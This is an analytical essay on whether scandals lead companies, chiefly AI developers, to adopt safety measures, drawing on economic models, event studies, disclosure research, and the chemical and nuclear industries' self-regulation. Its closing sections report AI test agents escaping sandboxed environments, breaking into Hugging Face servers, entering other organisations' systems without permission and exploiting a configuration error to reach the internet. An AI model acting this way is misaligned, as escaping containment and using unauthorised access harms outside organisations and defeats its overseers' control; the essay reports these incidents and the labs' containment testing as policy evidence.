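The table shows the average payoffs for one of the study's settings. The creator gains 0.4 from adoption and loses 0.2 if it makes its product safe. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The careful outlet is right 90% of the time and charges 0.05.

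| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Safe creator's payoff | Unsafe creator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Adopt everything | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Follow the careless outlet | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Follow the careful outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A safe creator earns more than an unsafe one only when it meets a user who follows the careful outlet. Users who adopt everything or refuse everything do nothing for safety, because they treat all creators alike.

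If all users follow the careful outlet, a safe creator earns 0.16 and an unsafe one 0.04, so safe products spread. If the outlet is right only 70% of the time, it warns users off 30% of safe products and recommends 30% of unsafe ones. A safe creator then earns 0.08 and an unsafe one 0.12, so unsafe products spread even though every user still follows the outlet.

More generally, the payoffs imply that safety is worthwhile for creators when the share of users who follow the careful outlet exceeds

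c_c/((2q − 1) × b_c)

where c_c is the cost of safety and b_c is the creator's gain from an adoption. At 90% accuracy, this share is 62.5%. It falls to 31% if safety costs half as much. At 75% accuracy, every user would have to follow the outlet, and below that no number of readers is enough.

### Why users stop paying attention

Users also need a reason to pay for careful reporting. In the example, following the careful outlet is their best choice only when between 30% and 88% of creators are safe. Below that range, users do better by refusing everything, and above it, warnings are so rarely needed that users do better by adopting everything.

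This produces a cycle like the earlier one between regulators and developers. When most products are safe, users stop paying for careful reporting, and they start again once creators have cut back on safety. Cheaper information reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even if the careful outlet were free, users would do better to adopt everything once 95% of creators were safe, because the outlet sometimes warns against good products.

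With the payoffs in the table, the range in which users pay for information disappears when its price reaches about 0.21. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report a higher limit of about 0.35 from their simulations, and a limit of about 0.25 for the cost of safety, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The market can also collapse, with all creators unsafe and all users refusing to adopt. In a collapsed market, a single user who paid for careful reporting would lose 0.13, and a single safe creator would lose what it spent on safety. In the setting shown in the table, the simulated market cycled when 50% of creators started out safe and collapsed when 45% did. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried almost 1.2 million starting points in a related setting, and 38.6% led to collapse. But when they simulated 100 users and 50 creators who occasionally tried something new at random, the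 market regularly recovered.

The model limits harm to the person who uses the product. It could describe a health chatbot that gives its users bad advice, but not a system that helps somebody attack strangers. Users also follow only one outlet, and outlets can be inaccurate but not biased. The media judge every creator in every round, which is more like the work of a product-testing magazine than the coverage of a scandal. A real scandal is a sudden burst of attention to one company, and the model does not show how long users would remember it.

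### Whether investors punish failures

Several of the studies below examined how investors reacted to bad press about AI, but none measured whether users abandoned an AI product because of it. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's share price would have moved without some event, and treat the difference from the actual price as the event's effect. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' value.

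Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) give a far larger estimate in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* They found that AI incidents cost American financial companies an average of 21% of their market value in the short term. But they studied only five companies. If three lost 2% and the other two lost half their value, the average would be almost the same, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical incident. With so few companies, other bad news about one or two of them could also distort the result. The five had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without incidents, but these problems may have come before the incidents.

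The figure is also inconsistent with research on other technology failures. *Effects of information technology failures on the market value of firms* analysed 213 newspaper reports and found that share prices fell by an average of 2% over two days. Failures of new systems hurt share prices more than failures of systems already in use, which may be relevant to AI products.

For a company worth $1 trillion, even a 2% fall in share price is a loss of $20 billion, far more than most safety measures would cost. However, a two-day fall may not last, and managers would compare it with the cost of a safety measure only if they thought the measure would have prevented the incident. Some of the most prominent AI developers, including OpenAI, have also been private companies, with no daily share price that a scandal could lower.

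### Which harms appear in companies' warnings to investors

If incidents regularly threatened companies' profits, the companies' warnings to investors should reflect this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these descriptions with incidents in three public databases. It sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information, and found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident.

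| When the company's filings mentioned that type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither before nor after | 950 (50.0%) |

After an incident, companies rarely changed what they told investors. When they had not mentioned that type of risk before, they added it in only 9% of cases. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

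Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mention a risk in their filings when somebody can make them pay for the harm. A crash victim can sue, but nobody in particular can claim compensation because the public is less well informed. Fraud fell in between, with filings leaving out the risk in 42% of incidents. Many of these incidents involved outsiders misusing a company's system to cheat people who had little power to make the company pay.

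This supports the idea that reputation and liability work best when the harm also hurts the company. But the study examined what companies wrote, not what incidents cost them or what safety measures they took. A company may fix a fault and still consider it too small to mention to investors. That could explain why Amazon and Apple rarely mentioned the risks behind their incidents, since almost any single incident looks minor for companies of their size.

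The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but incidents can't easily explain this improvement either. Companies began to mention many types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests a common cause rather than separate lessons from each company's failures.

AI models did most of the sorting, although their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on the samples checked. The criteria for a match are also loose, because a vague sentence about inaccurate AI counts as a warning about any incident involving false information.

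Jiang and others, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. A company might therefore protect its share price by disclosing a danger, even if it does nothing to reduce it.

### How staff use other companies' failures

Employees who want more spending on safety can use a scandal as an argument even if the share price doesn't fall. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. Their jobs had all let them see or influence how much priority the company gave to "responsible AI", which in these interviews mostly meant fairness and ethics.

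Every interviewee named fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said it was useful to show colleagues a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this "the most effective thing". In the media model, a creator is harmed only by its own bad reputation, but these accounts suggest that a scandal at one company can also win support for safety at others. Some interviewees also feared lawsuits, because even a weak case could force a company to hand over embarrassing documents.

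Bad press could also discourage safety work, or at least lead companies to hide it. One company was doing such work but avoided talking about it or introducing anything visible, because it feared journalists would criticise the attempt. Good press had little influence, except that one company felt it had to live up to a public ethics award. Companies that expect more blame than credit for safety work have a reason to keep it quiet.

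Publicity was also only one of several pressures. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned legal compliance, and most said that responsible AI came second to making a useful product and earning revenue. The excitement over generative AI made more people aware of its dangers, but one interviewee said it gave the business side even more momentum.

These interviews show how a scandal could affect decisions inside a company, but not how often it does. The researchers found their interviewees partly through personal contacts and asked what had succeeded in the past, so people who had tried the same argument and failed were less likely to appear. The researchers also did not check whether the support interviewees described led to new safety measures.

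### How companies respond in public

Developers and organisations that use AI systems rarely respond publicly to incidents, at least in the records that researchers have examined. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. The database's editors had tagged reports as responses for only 48 of the incidents. The database defines a response as a public, official acknowledgement by the developer or the organisation using the system, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet this definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or a remark that a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson.

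Only five of the tagged reports were official responses that companies volunteered. One came from Microsoft, after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another concerned a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they would learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

Incidents in the database had a tagged response less often when a single known organisation had both developed the system and put it into use. Such cases made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey school, for example, parents organised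 meetings and politicians called for new laws. Blame can therefore lead to regulation even when no company is known to be responsible, but it then gives no particular developer a reason to change.

The database is not a representative sample, because it relies on news reports, almost all in English, and a few people submitted many of them. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and could easily have missed some. A company may also correct a fault without announcing it. The low count is therefore good evidence that companies seldom explain themselves in public, but weak evidence that they seldom change anything.

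Some companies made large changes after a scandal. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Regulators or courts were involved in both cases, so bad publicity was not the only pressure.

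### Competition for scientists

Companies may also adopt safety commitments for reasons unrelated to any scandal. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, argue that companies do so to recruit AI scientists. These scientists are scarce, and many care about how companies use their work. A company that needs them has to offer more than money, and published principles may be part of the offer.

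Ahmed and Jia's research assistants searched the websites of 8,734 companies involved in AI and found responsible AI principles at 125 of them, or 1.4%. The researchers measured each company's demand for AI scientists by counting its advertisements for AI jobs that required a doctorate. A one-unit rise in this measure, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 22% higher odds of having published principles. If one company had a 5% chance of having published them, a similar company one unit higher on the scale would have about a 6% chance.

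Several details fit the recruitment explanation. The link was clear for deep learning scientists but not for other AI scientists. Deep learning is the method behind most recent advances, and its experts were the scarcest. Companies whose researchers wrote more papers with universities, where most research on responsible AI takes place, were also more likely to publish principles. The number of AI patents a company held made no clear difference.

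But this is a correlation, and the main calculations use only 496 observations because financial data were missing for most companies. The companies that hire the most AI scientists are also among the most closely watched, so they may have published principles because they feared scandals. Ahmed and Jia did not measure press coverage or past incidents. They adjusted for company size, revenue and research spending, which should remove some of the difference in scrutiny but perhaps not all of it. They also acknowledge that companies doing more AI research may be more aware of its dangers.

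Bad publicity can drive away scientists as well as customers. In 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, saying the work conflicted with its new AI principles, which it had introduced amid employee protests over an earlier military project. Losing scientists would do the most harm when they are hard to replace. If scandals work mainly this way, their effect should weaken as experts become easier to hire, even if the press remains just as critical.

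Publishing principles is also a form of adoption that takes little effort. Ahmed and Jia found that companies' principles covered similar themes, including privacy, transparency and fairness. Their data do not show whether companies with principles tested their models more thoroughly or ever delayed a release.

### Separating scandal from other causes

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a scandal on the adoption of safety measures by AI companies. The event studies did not follow what companies did next, and the interviews had no comparison group.

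The closest evidence comes from studies of published safety measurements. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two. Raji and Buolamwini found that AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published those differences. The other study found that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. Both studies measured improvements in the product or workplace, not promises to improve. Unlike an audit, though, a scandal may not identify a specific fault or lead to a repeat of the same test, so a company may not know what to fix or expect outsiders to check.

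A direct test would compare companies hit by a scandal with similar companies that were not, and count safety measures such as outside audits or pre-release tests in both groups over several years. But careless companies probably have more scandals, which could bias the comparison. It would also understate the effect if the interviewees are right that one company's failure persuades its rivals to act, because both groups would then improve. Researchers could partly avoid these problems by comparing different safety measures within the same companies. For instance, a scandal over leaked conversations should lead companies to strengthen privacy more than their tests for biological weapons, while a general rise in concern or a shortage of scientists should affect both.

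## How scandals lead whole industries to regulate themselves

A disaster at one company often costs its competitors money too. In several older industries, even careful companies lost money after a rival's accident, whereas in one variant of the race model customers move to the careful company. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, gives examples. When a drug company recalled a product, the combined value of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company at fault. After somebody poisoned the painkiller Tylenol, companies that sold over-the-counter medicines lost about $4 billion in market value.

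When outsiders blame a whole industry for a scandal, it is partly because they cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. Governments may also find it easier to treat an industry as a whole. When American officials could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, they charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up. A scandal can therefore lead competitors to adopt safety measures together, hoping to avoid a law that would bind them all.

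### Doing just enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats voluntary restraint as a way for an industry to deter political action. Citizens who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. If the industry restrains itself first, a law would add less, and the campaign may no longer be worth its cost.

An example with invented numbers shows how much restraint that takes. Suppose each unit of pollution control is worth $10 million to the public, and z units cost the industry z² million dollars. A law would require four units. A campaign for the law costs the public $10 million and has a 50% chance of success.

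If the industry does nothing, the public can expect a $20 million benefit from a campaign that costs $10 million, so it goes ahead. The industry then has a 50% chance of paying $16 million, an expected cost of $8 million. If the industry provides two units voluntarily, a law would add only two more. A 50% chance of getting those is worth $10 million, which is no more than the campaign costs, so the public drops it. The industry then pays $4 million instead of an expected $8 million, and the public gets $20 million of benefits instead of an expected $10 million after campaign costs.

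The industry's best choice depends on how expensive it is to campaign.

| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary control needed to prevent it | Cost of that control | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | none | none | nothing, since no campaign is coming |
| $15 million | 1 unit | $1 million | provides 1 unit |
| $10 million | 2 units | $4 million | provides 2 units |
| $5 million | 3 units | $9 million | nothing, and risks the law |

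A scandal makes people easier to organise. If it lowers the cost of a campaign from $25 million to $10 million, an industry that was doing nothing provides two units of control. If it lowers the cost to $5 million, preventing the campaign costs the industry more than the expected cost of the law, so it does better to risk the law. Once the anger fades and a campaign costs $25 million again, the industry has no further reason to pay for control. It may keep equipment it has already bought, but it would save money by dropping measures with running costs, such as regular inspections.

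Both sides gain in the $10 million case partly because nobody spends money on a campaign. A law that passed without a campaign would be better for society as a whole. Its four units would be worth $40 million and cost $16 million, for a surplus of $24 million, compared with $16 million from the two voluntary units.

The public loses if it believes a promise that the industry does not keep. Giving up the campaign costs the public an expected $10 million, so it needs at least one real unit of control in return. If the industry announces two units but delivers half of one, the public is $5 million worse off than if it had campaigned.

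*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A joint pledge may therefore protect an industry from a law better than the same promises made by only a few companies.

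The example treats the industry as a single decision-maker, but individual companies can free-ride. Suppose ten equal companies each provide a tenth of the two units, at a cost of $0.4 million each. If one drops out and the public notices, the campaign becomes worthwhile again and the company faces an expected cost of $0.8 million from the law, so it does better to contribute. If outsiders cannot see who contributes, the company saves $0.4 million by dropping out and risks little. Even if outsiders can see, no company would start alone, because providing both units would cost it $40 million. Somebody has to bring the companies together, and a trade association is an obvious candidate.

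Maxwell and colleagues tested the central prediction on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less. This supports the model, but membership could also rise because customers, employees and local officials care more about pollution, and any of them might press companies to clean up without a new law.

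### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The leak soon made insurers reluctant to cover American operations involving chemicals, even those that posed no danger to the public. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

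A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled learning that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from someone else's accident. In October 1989, nearly five years after Bhopal, the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Its ten principles and six codes listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and informing neighbours about risks.

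The codes told companies what to do but set no targets for the results. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company had to reduce its waste but could decide by how much. Using less paper in its offices might have been enough. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to verify the report.

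The association could in principle expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none for this when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". American competition law also limits how far rival companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

The association relied instead on embarrassment and advice. Executives compared their companies' progress in closed meetings, and companies that were ahead could show the others how to improve. These methods could work without formal penalties, but they let companies free-ride in two ways. Careless companies could join to hide among careful ones, and any member could adopt the codes on paper without doing the work they required.

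### Pollution and accidents among members

King and Lenox found signs that both had happened. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

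Larger companies, better-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to belong to the association. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members.

Members of Responsible Care then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 because companies outside the programme sped up. Members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies that had not joined.

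The gap was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between companies. This is weaker evidence against the gap than it seems, because the method can detect an effect of membership only at companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. The more secure finding is that no version of the analysis showed members improving faster.

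Later estimates covered more years and addressed the problem that companies chose whether to join. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The difference is large, given that pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year.

Yet membership seems to have reduced accidents over the same years, by an estimated 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%.

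| Result | Plants or companies | Period | Estimated effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement in emissions | about 1,500 companies | 1987–1996 | slower, or no clear difference |
| Amount of pollution | 3,278 plants | 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher |
| Accidents, main method | 2,963 plants | 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Accidents, matched plants | 2,963 plants | 1988–2001 | 0.66 fewer per 100 plants a year |

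Most results suggest that Responsible Care did not help with pollution, though they measure different things. For example, a member could pollute more than a similar non-member and still be improving at the same rate. The results for accidents differ more sharply from those for pollution, and companies' incentives may explain why. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its staff and makes the news, so a company gains directly from advice on preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and a company that has joined a respected programme may face fewer questions about them.

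Part of the difference may come from how researchers handled self-selection. If dirtier companies were more likely to join, a simple comparison mixes the programme's effect with the differences that led companies to join. Dirty companies often have cheap improvements left to make, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. But King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirty only because they reported their emissions more carefully. Those members may also have already made the easy cuts, which would make the programme look less effective.

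The main estimate of the reduction in accidents uses pressure from pollution regulators as an instrumental variable, meaning something that pushes companies to join but should not affect their accidents in any other way. If companies under such pressure also replaced old pipes and valves, they would have had fewer accidents even without Responsible Care, and the estimate would be too high. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme avoids this assumption and gives a reduction less than a quarter as large. However, matching cannot account for differences missing from the data, such as how seriously managers took safety before joining.

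The exact sizes of the reductions are also doubtful because the estimates are inconsistent. For accidents that involved production processes or breaches of the codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants a year, or 85.9%. Dividing each reduction by its percentage implies that, without the programme, 100 plants would have had about 4.3 accidents of all kinds a year, but 6.7 of this narrower kind. Both figures cannot describe the same plants, because the total includes the narrower kind. It is therefore reasonable to believe that membership reduced accidents, but much less clear by how much.

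### Whether one company's accident still hurt the others

Responsible Care was also meant to restore the industry's reputation. Barnett and King tested whether it did by examining 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. For each accident, they ran an event study of the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the next five days. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

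Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, as much as companies lost from their own accidents on average over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other companies was negligible.

Barnett and King also compared accidents at members with accidents at non-members. Under Responsible Care, an accident at a member did less harm to the rest of the industry. But when an accident happened elsewhere, members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members, so companies could free-ride by not joining. Barnett and King do not explain why members took part anyway, though they mention a suggestion that large chemical companies pressured the smaller chemical companies that supply them.

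Barnett and King attribute the benefit to openness. Members gave thousands of plant tours, warned neighbours about risks and helped each other respond to emergencies, so people may have learned less that was new or alarming from an accident. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, and the association also spent millions on advertising over the same years.

The timing is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Memories of Bhopal would have faded by the 1990s anyway, although a measure of the time since the disaster did not explain the results. The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least certain, because only about 4% of the observations date from then, which suggests just three or four accidents. The analysis has more than 30,000 observations because it counts hundreds of companies' share-price reactions to each accident. Share prices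 within an industry tend to move together, so these reactions are not independent evidence.

If the result is right, it creates a problem for safety. In the model of pre-emption, an industry has to reduce the harm it does to calm the public, but Responsible Care seems to have calmed investors even though its members' pollution fell no faster than other companies'. King and Lenox observe that companies can protect a shared reputation by changing what people think, whereas fishermen can protect a shared fishing ground only by catching fewer fish.

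### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Share prices fell across the electricity industry, and Barnett and King wrote nearly 30 years later that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant since the accident. Companies that ran other plants realised that another accident anywhere might close every plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," said the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the companies set up that year.

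INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to each plant, usually about every two years, to watch people work, examine equipment and interview managers. It then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The institute keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the heads of the other nuclear companies, who know that another company's badly run plant endangers their own business.

The ratings also affect what companies pay for insurance. American nuclear operators insure their plants against damage through a mutual company that they own, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The owner of a poorly rated plant therefore pays more every year, even if the plant never has an accident. This arrangement also suits the insurer's owners, who would all share the cost of a disaster at a rival's plant.

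A company that ignored both its peers and its insurer would still face the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly. But King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. After that, other companies had good reason to believe INPO's private warnings, and INPO did not need its own power to punish them because it could report them to the commission.

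King and Lenox cite a detailed study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after the same accident.

### Why some programmes last

The two programmes began in a similar way but differed in almost everything that could make a promise binding.

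| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | every American nuclear operator |
| Who checked | each company checked itself | visiting teams of experts |
| Cost of falling short | embarrassment and offers of help | pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible referral to the regulator |
| Competition between members | ordinary commercial competition | limited by government regulation |

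We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can discover how a company behaves and penalize it for falling short. These could be a regulator, an independent certifier, or journalists and campaigners with access to good data. The difference in the last row may matter just as much. Nuclear companies had little to gain from overtaking each other, so they could share their methods and accept delays without losing much. Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely.

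Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, provide broader evidence on when companies carry out the self-regulation they announce. They studied which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act went on to comply better with the law after promising to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through, although the public most needs to be able to trust their promises.

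Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. This complicates the model of pre-emption, in which companies act only because a law is threatened. A threat may produce many promises but attract companies that want only to deflect it, while companies that come forward unprompted are more likely to be sincere. Programmes that follow a scandal are usually started under threat, so they particularly need regular inspection afterwards. However, regulators did not choose at random which facilities to inspect or threaten, so some of these differences may reflect the kinds of facility they chose.

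Inspection also matters because the threat of a new law fades. By the late 1990s, chemical companies had less to fear from Congress than they had just after Bhopal, and little else made them follow the codes. Nuclear operators had a permanent regulator to fear, whether or not the public still thought about Three Mile Island.

The chemical industry eventually moved in the same direction. Its leaders conceded that the results had been disappointing. According to Barnett and King, new managers disciplined some lax members, partly because published research had suggested that the programme was not reducing pollution. Independent certification followed in the early 2000s. The studies of pollution and accidents end by 2001, so they describe the programme when companies still assessed their own compliance.

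## What AI companies adopted after the scandals of 2024 to 2026

The American chemical industry took years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care. AI companies have responded to scandals much faster, once on the very day of a lawsuit. But a company can act that quickly only if the measure is easy or already in preparation, so a prompt response may owe little to the scandal. Six questions help to separate what a scandal caused from what merely came after it:

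- What did companies adopt, and which companies were they?
- How soon after the scandal did they adopt it?
- Had they already planned it?
- Did companies with no part in the scandal adopt it too?
- Can anyone outside the company check it?
- Has it lasted?

When companies that had no part in a scandal adopt a safety measure after it, the reason is unclear. The scandal may have frightened them, or a new law may have affected every company at once. Comparing dates resolves some of these cases, because a law signed before a scandal cannot be a result of it.

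### Teenagers and chatbots

In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. Character.AI announced new protections the same day, including a message that points users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. The company must have prepared these protections earlier, perhaps because it expected the lawsuit.

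Character.AI let under-18s keep having open-ended conversations with its characters for another year, until November 2025. By then more families had sued, and two American senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company may therefore have acted as much to prevent a law as to repair its reputation.

OpenAI faced a similar lawsuit in August 2025 from the parents of a 16-year-old boy, and introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about five weeks later. It said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing of the release more than the decision to build the controls. Parents can set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT and receive alerts about signs of acute distress, but only if the family links its accounts. In January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, so that some protections can apply without any action by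 parents.

It is hard to tell whether these cases influenced companies that nobody had blamed. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, but Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded information from seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI. These three companies therefore faced pressure from a regulator as well as the press.

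California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A state senator introduced the bill three months after the Florida lawsuit and seven months before the one against OpenAI. The OpenAI lawsuit therefore could not have prompted the bill, though it may have helped it pass. People harmed by a violation can sue, which gives companies a reason to keep these protections after public attention moves on.

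Lawsuits remain the main outside check. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The states have not proved their claims, and some of the conversations at issue may date from before the protections were added. A court could establish which protections were working at the time, which outsiders cannot learn from company announcements.

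### Sexualised images from Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people in this way.

In the five days between the two announcements, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. The second announcement is good evidence that outside pressure worked, because the company would have had little reason to announce a weaker restriction first if it had already planned to stop these edits for everyone.

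The restrictions did not fully work. In early February, Grok still produced sexualised images in most of Reuters' tests, even when reporters said that the people shown had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests. The scandal thus pushed xAI towards a safeguard that its main rivals already had, but did little to raise the standard for other companies.

Lawmakers then made that standard compulsory in Europe. In November 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. Its proposal contained no ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers added one in 2026, along with a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, and both apply from 2 December 2026. Britain had already passed a law against creating such intimate images, and ministers brought it into force within weeks of the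 scandal.

In both places, lawmakers could act within a year because they already had a suitable law or bill. The European case also shows that a scandal can have a narrow effect, since the law that bans these images also postpones the duties on high-risk systems.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

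Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own. Anthropic made its first report on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations. Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

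Such openness is unusual. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study of AI incidents, companies had reported only 1.7% of the incidents themselves. OpenAI's disclosure probably made it easier for the other companies to disclose, because a company loses less by admitting a fault that a rival has just admitted, and may lose more if outsiders find it first. The later disclosures also helped OpenAI, which now says in its defense that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

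Many other responses followed over the next four months, and some had little to do with the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could it have happened without the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois enacts a law requiring outside audits | yes, because it came before the breach |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | unlikely |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | possibly |
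| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to embed outside evaluators | possibly, since worry about the pace of AI research was also growing |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again | possibly, since a new incident was the immediate cause |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | possibly, but probably not with its clause on hacking |
| 30 September | An official confirms an FTC inquiry into AI companies | yes, if it began before OpenAI's disclosure |
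| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the breach | no |

Reuters reported that OpenAI called for national rules. A company can ask for a law without changing its own practices, and a single national law might suit it better than several different state laws. The pauses and the evaluators are better evidence of adoption, because they take time and give outsiders something to check.

### Two pauses in training

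OpenAI's first pause, which Axios reported in August, covered some of the training of its latest models. The second began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

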